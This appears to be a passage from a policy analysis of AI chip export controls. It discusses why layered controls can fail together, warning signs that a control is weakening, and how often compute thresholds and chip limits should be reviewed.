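Suppose a diverted chip has to get past three checks, each of which misses 20 per cent of attempts. If the misses are unrelated, 0.8 per cent of attempts (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) get through, or about 4,000 of 480,000 H100-equivalents. If instead a single cause defeats all three checks at once in one case in ten, and each check still misses 20 per cent overall, about 10 per cent get through, or about 49,000 H100-equivalents.

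These controls often share causes of failure. An exporter's screening, a data centre's customer checks and a limit on who may query a model all depend on knowing who the customer is, so a customer that hides its owner well can get past all three. A small enforcement budget weakens every control BIS runs. Better methods simultaneously weaken every rule that counts FLOP or chips. One White House decision can relax several American controls.

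Two controls work better together when they rely on different evidence. A dummy server can fool an inspector who counts boxes, but it cannot sign a location request. Market prices provide evidence that does not depend on any company's honesty. The EUV ban rests on a Dutch licence as well as American pressure, so a change in US policy would not automatically end it.

Layered controls multiply each other's effect only when they act on the same route to compute. Smuggling, renting and domestic production are separate routes, so blocking one completely still leaves the others open. It may even widen them, because the blocked buyers can spend their money there instead. Officials should first make sure that every large route has at least one control, then add a second control of a different kind to the route that carries the most compute.

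### Signs that a control is losing force

- The Chinese premium on restricted servers falls from the 86 per cent of April 2026 back towards the 17 per cent of late 2025.
- A company launches a chip just under a legal limit, or customers move in numbers to a category that a rule exempts, such as recommender systems.
- CXMT's memory output runs ahead of SemiAnalysis's forecast of 100,000 HBM wafer starts a month by the end of 2028.
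- A Chinese developer trains a frontier-scale model on domestic chips and publishes enough detail for others to check.
- New models match those that a compute threshold was written for, with less than half the threshold's FLOP.
- Chinese models close the gap in months while the American leaders keep a steady pace.
- Under a limit on the leaders, compute moves into whatever the limit leaves out, such as reinforcement learning or chips rented from another company.

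Different controls need review at different intervals. If methods improve sixfold a year, the effective compute allowed under a fixed threshold grows by a factor of about 2.4 every six months, so reviewing the threshold twice a year is reasonable. Performance limits on chips need a yearly review, since Nvidia had the A800 on sale within months of the first rule. Rental rules also need a yearly review, and equipment controls can probably go two years without one unless a Chinese EUV machine produces working chips first. An expiry date, like the one in the AI Overwatch Act, forces a review, but it also lets buyers know how long they would have to wait.
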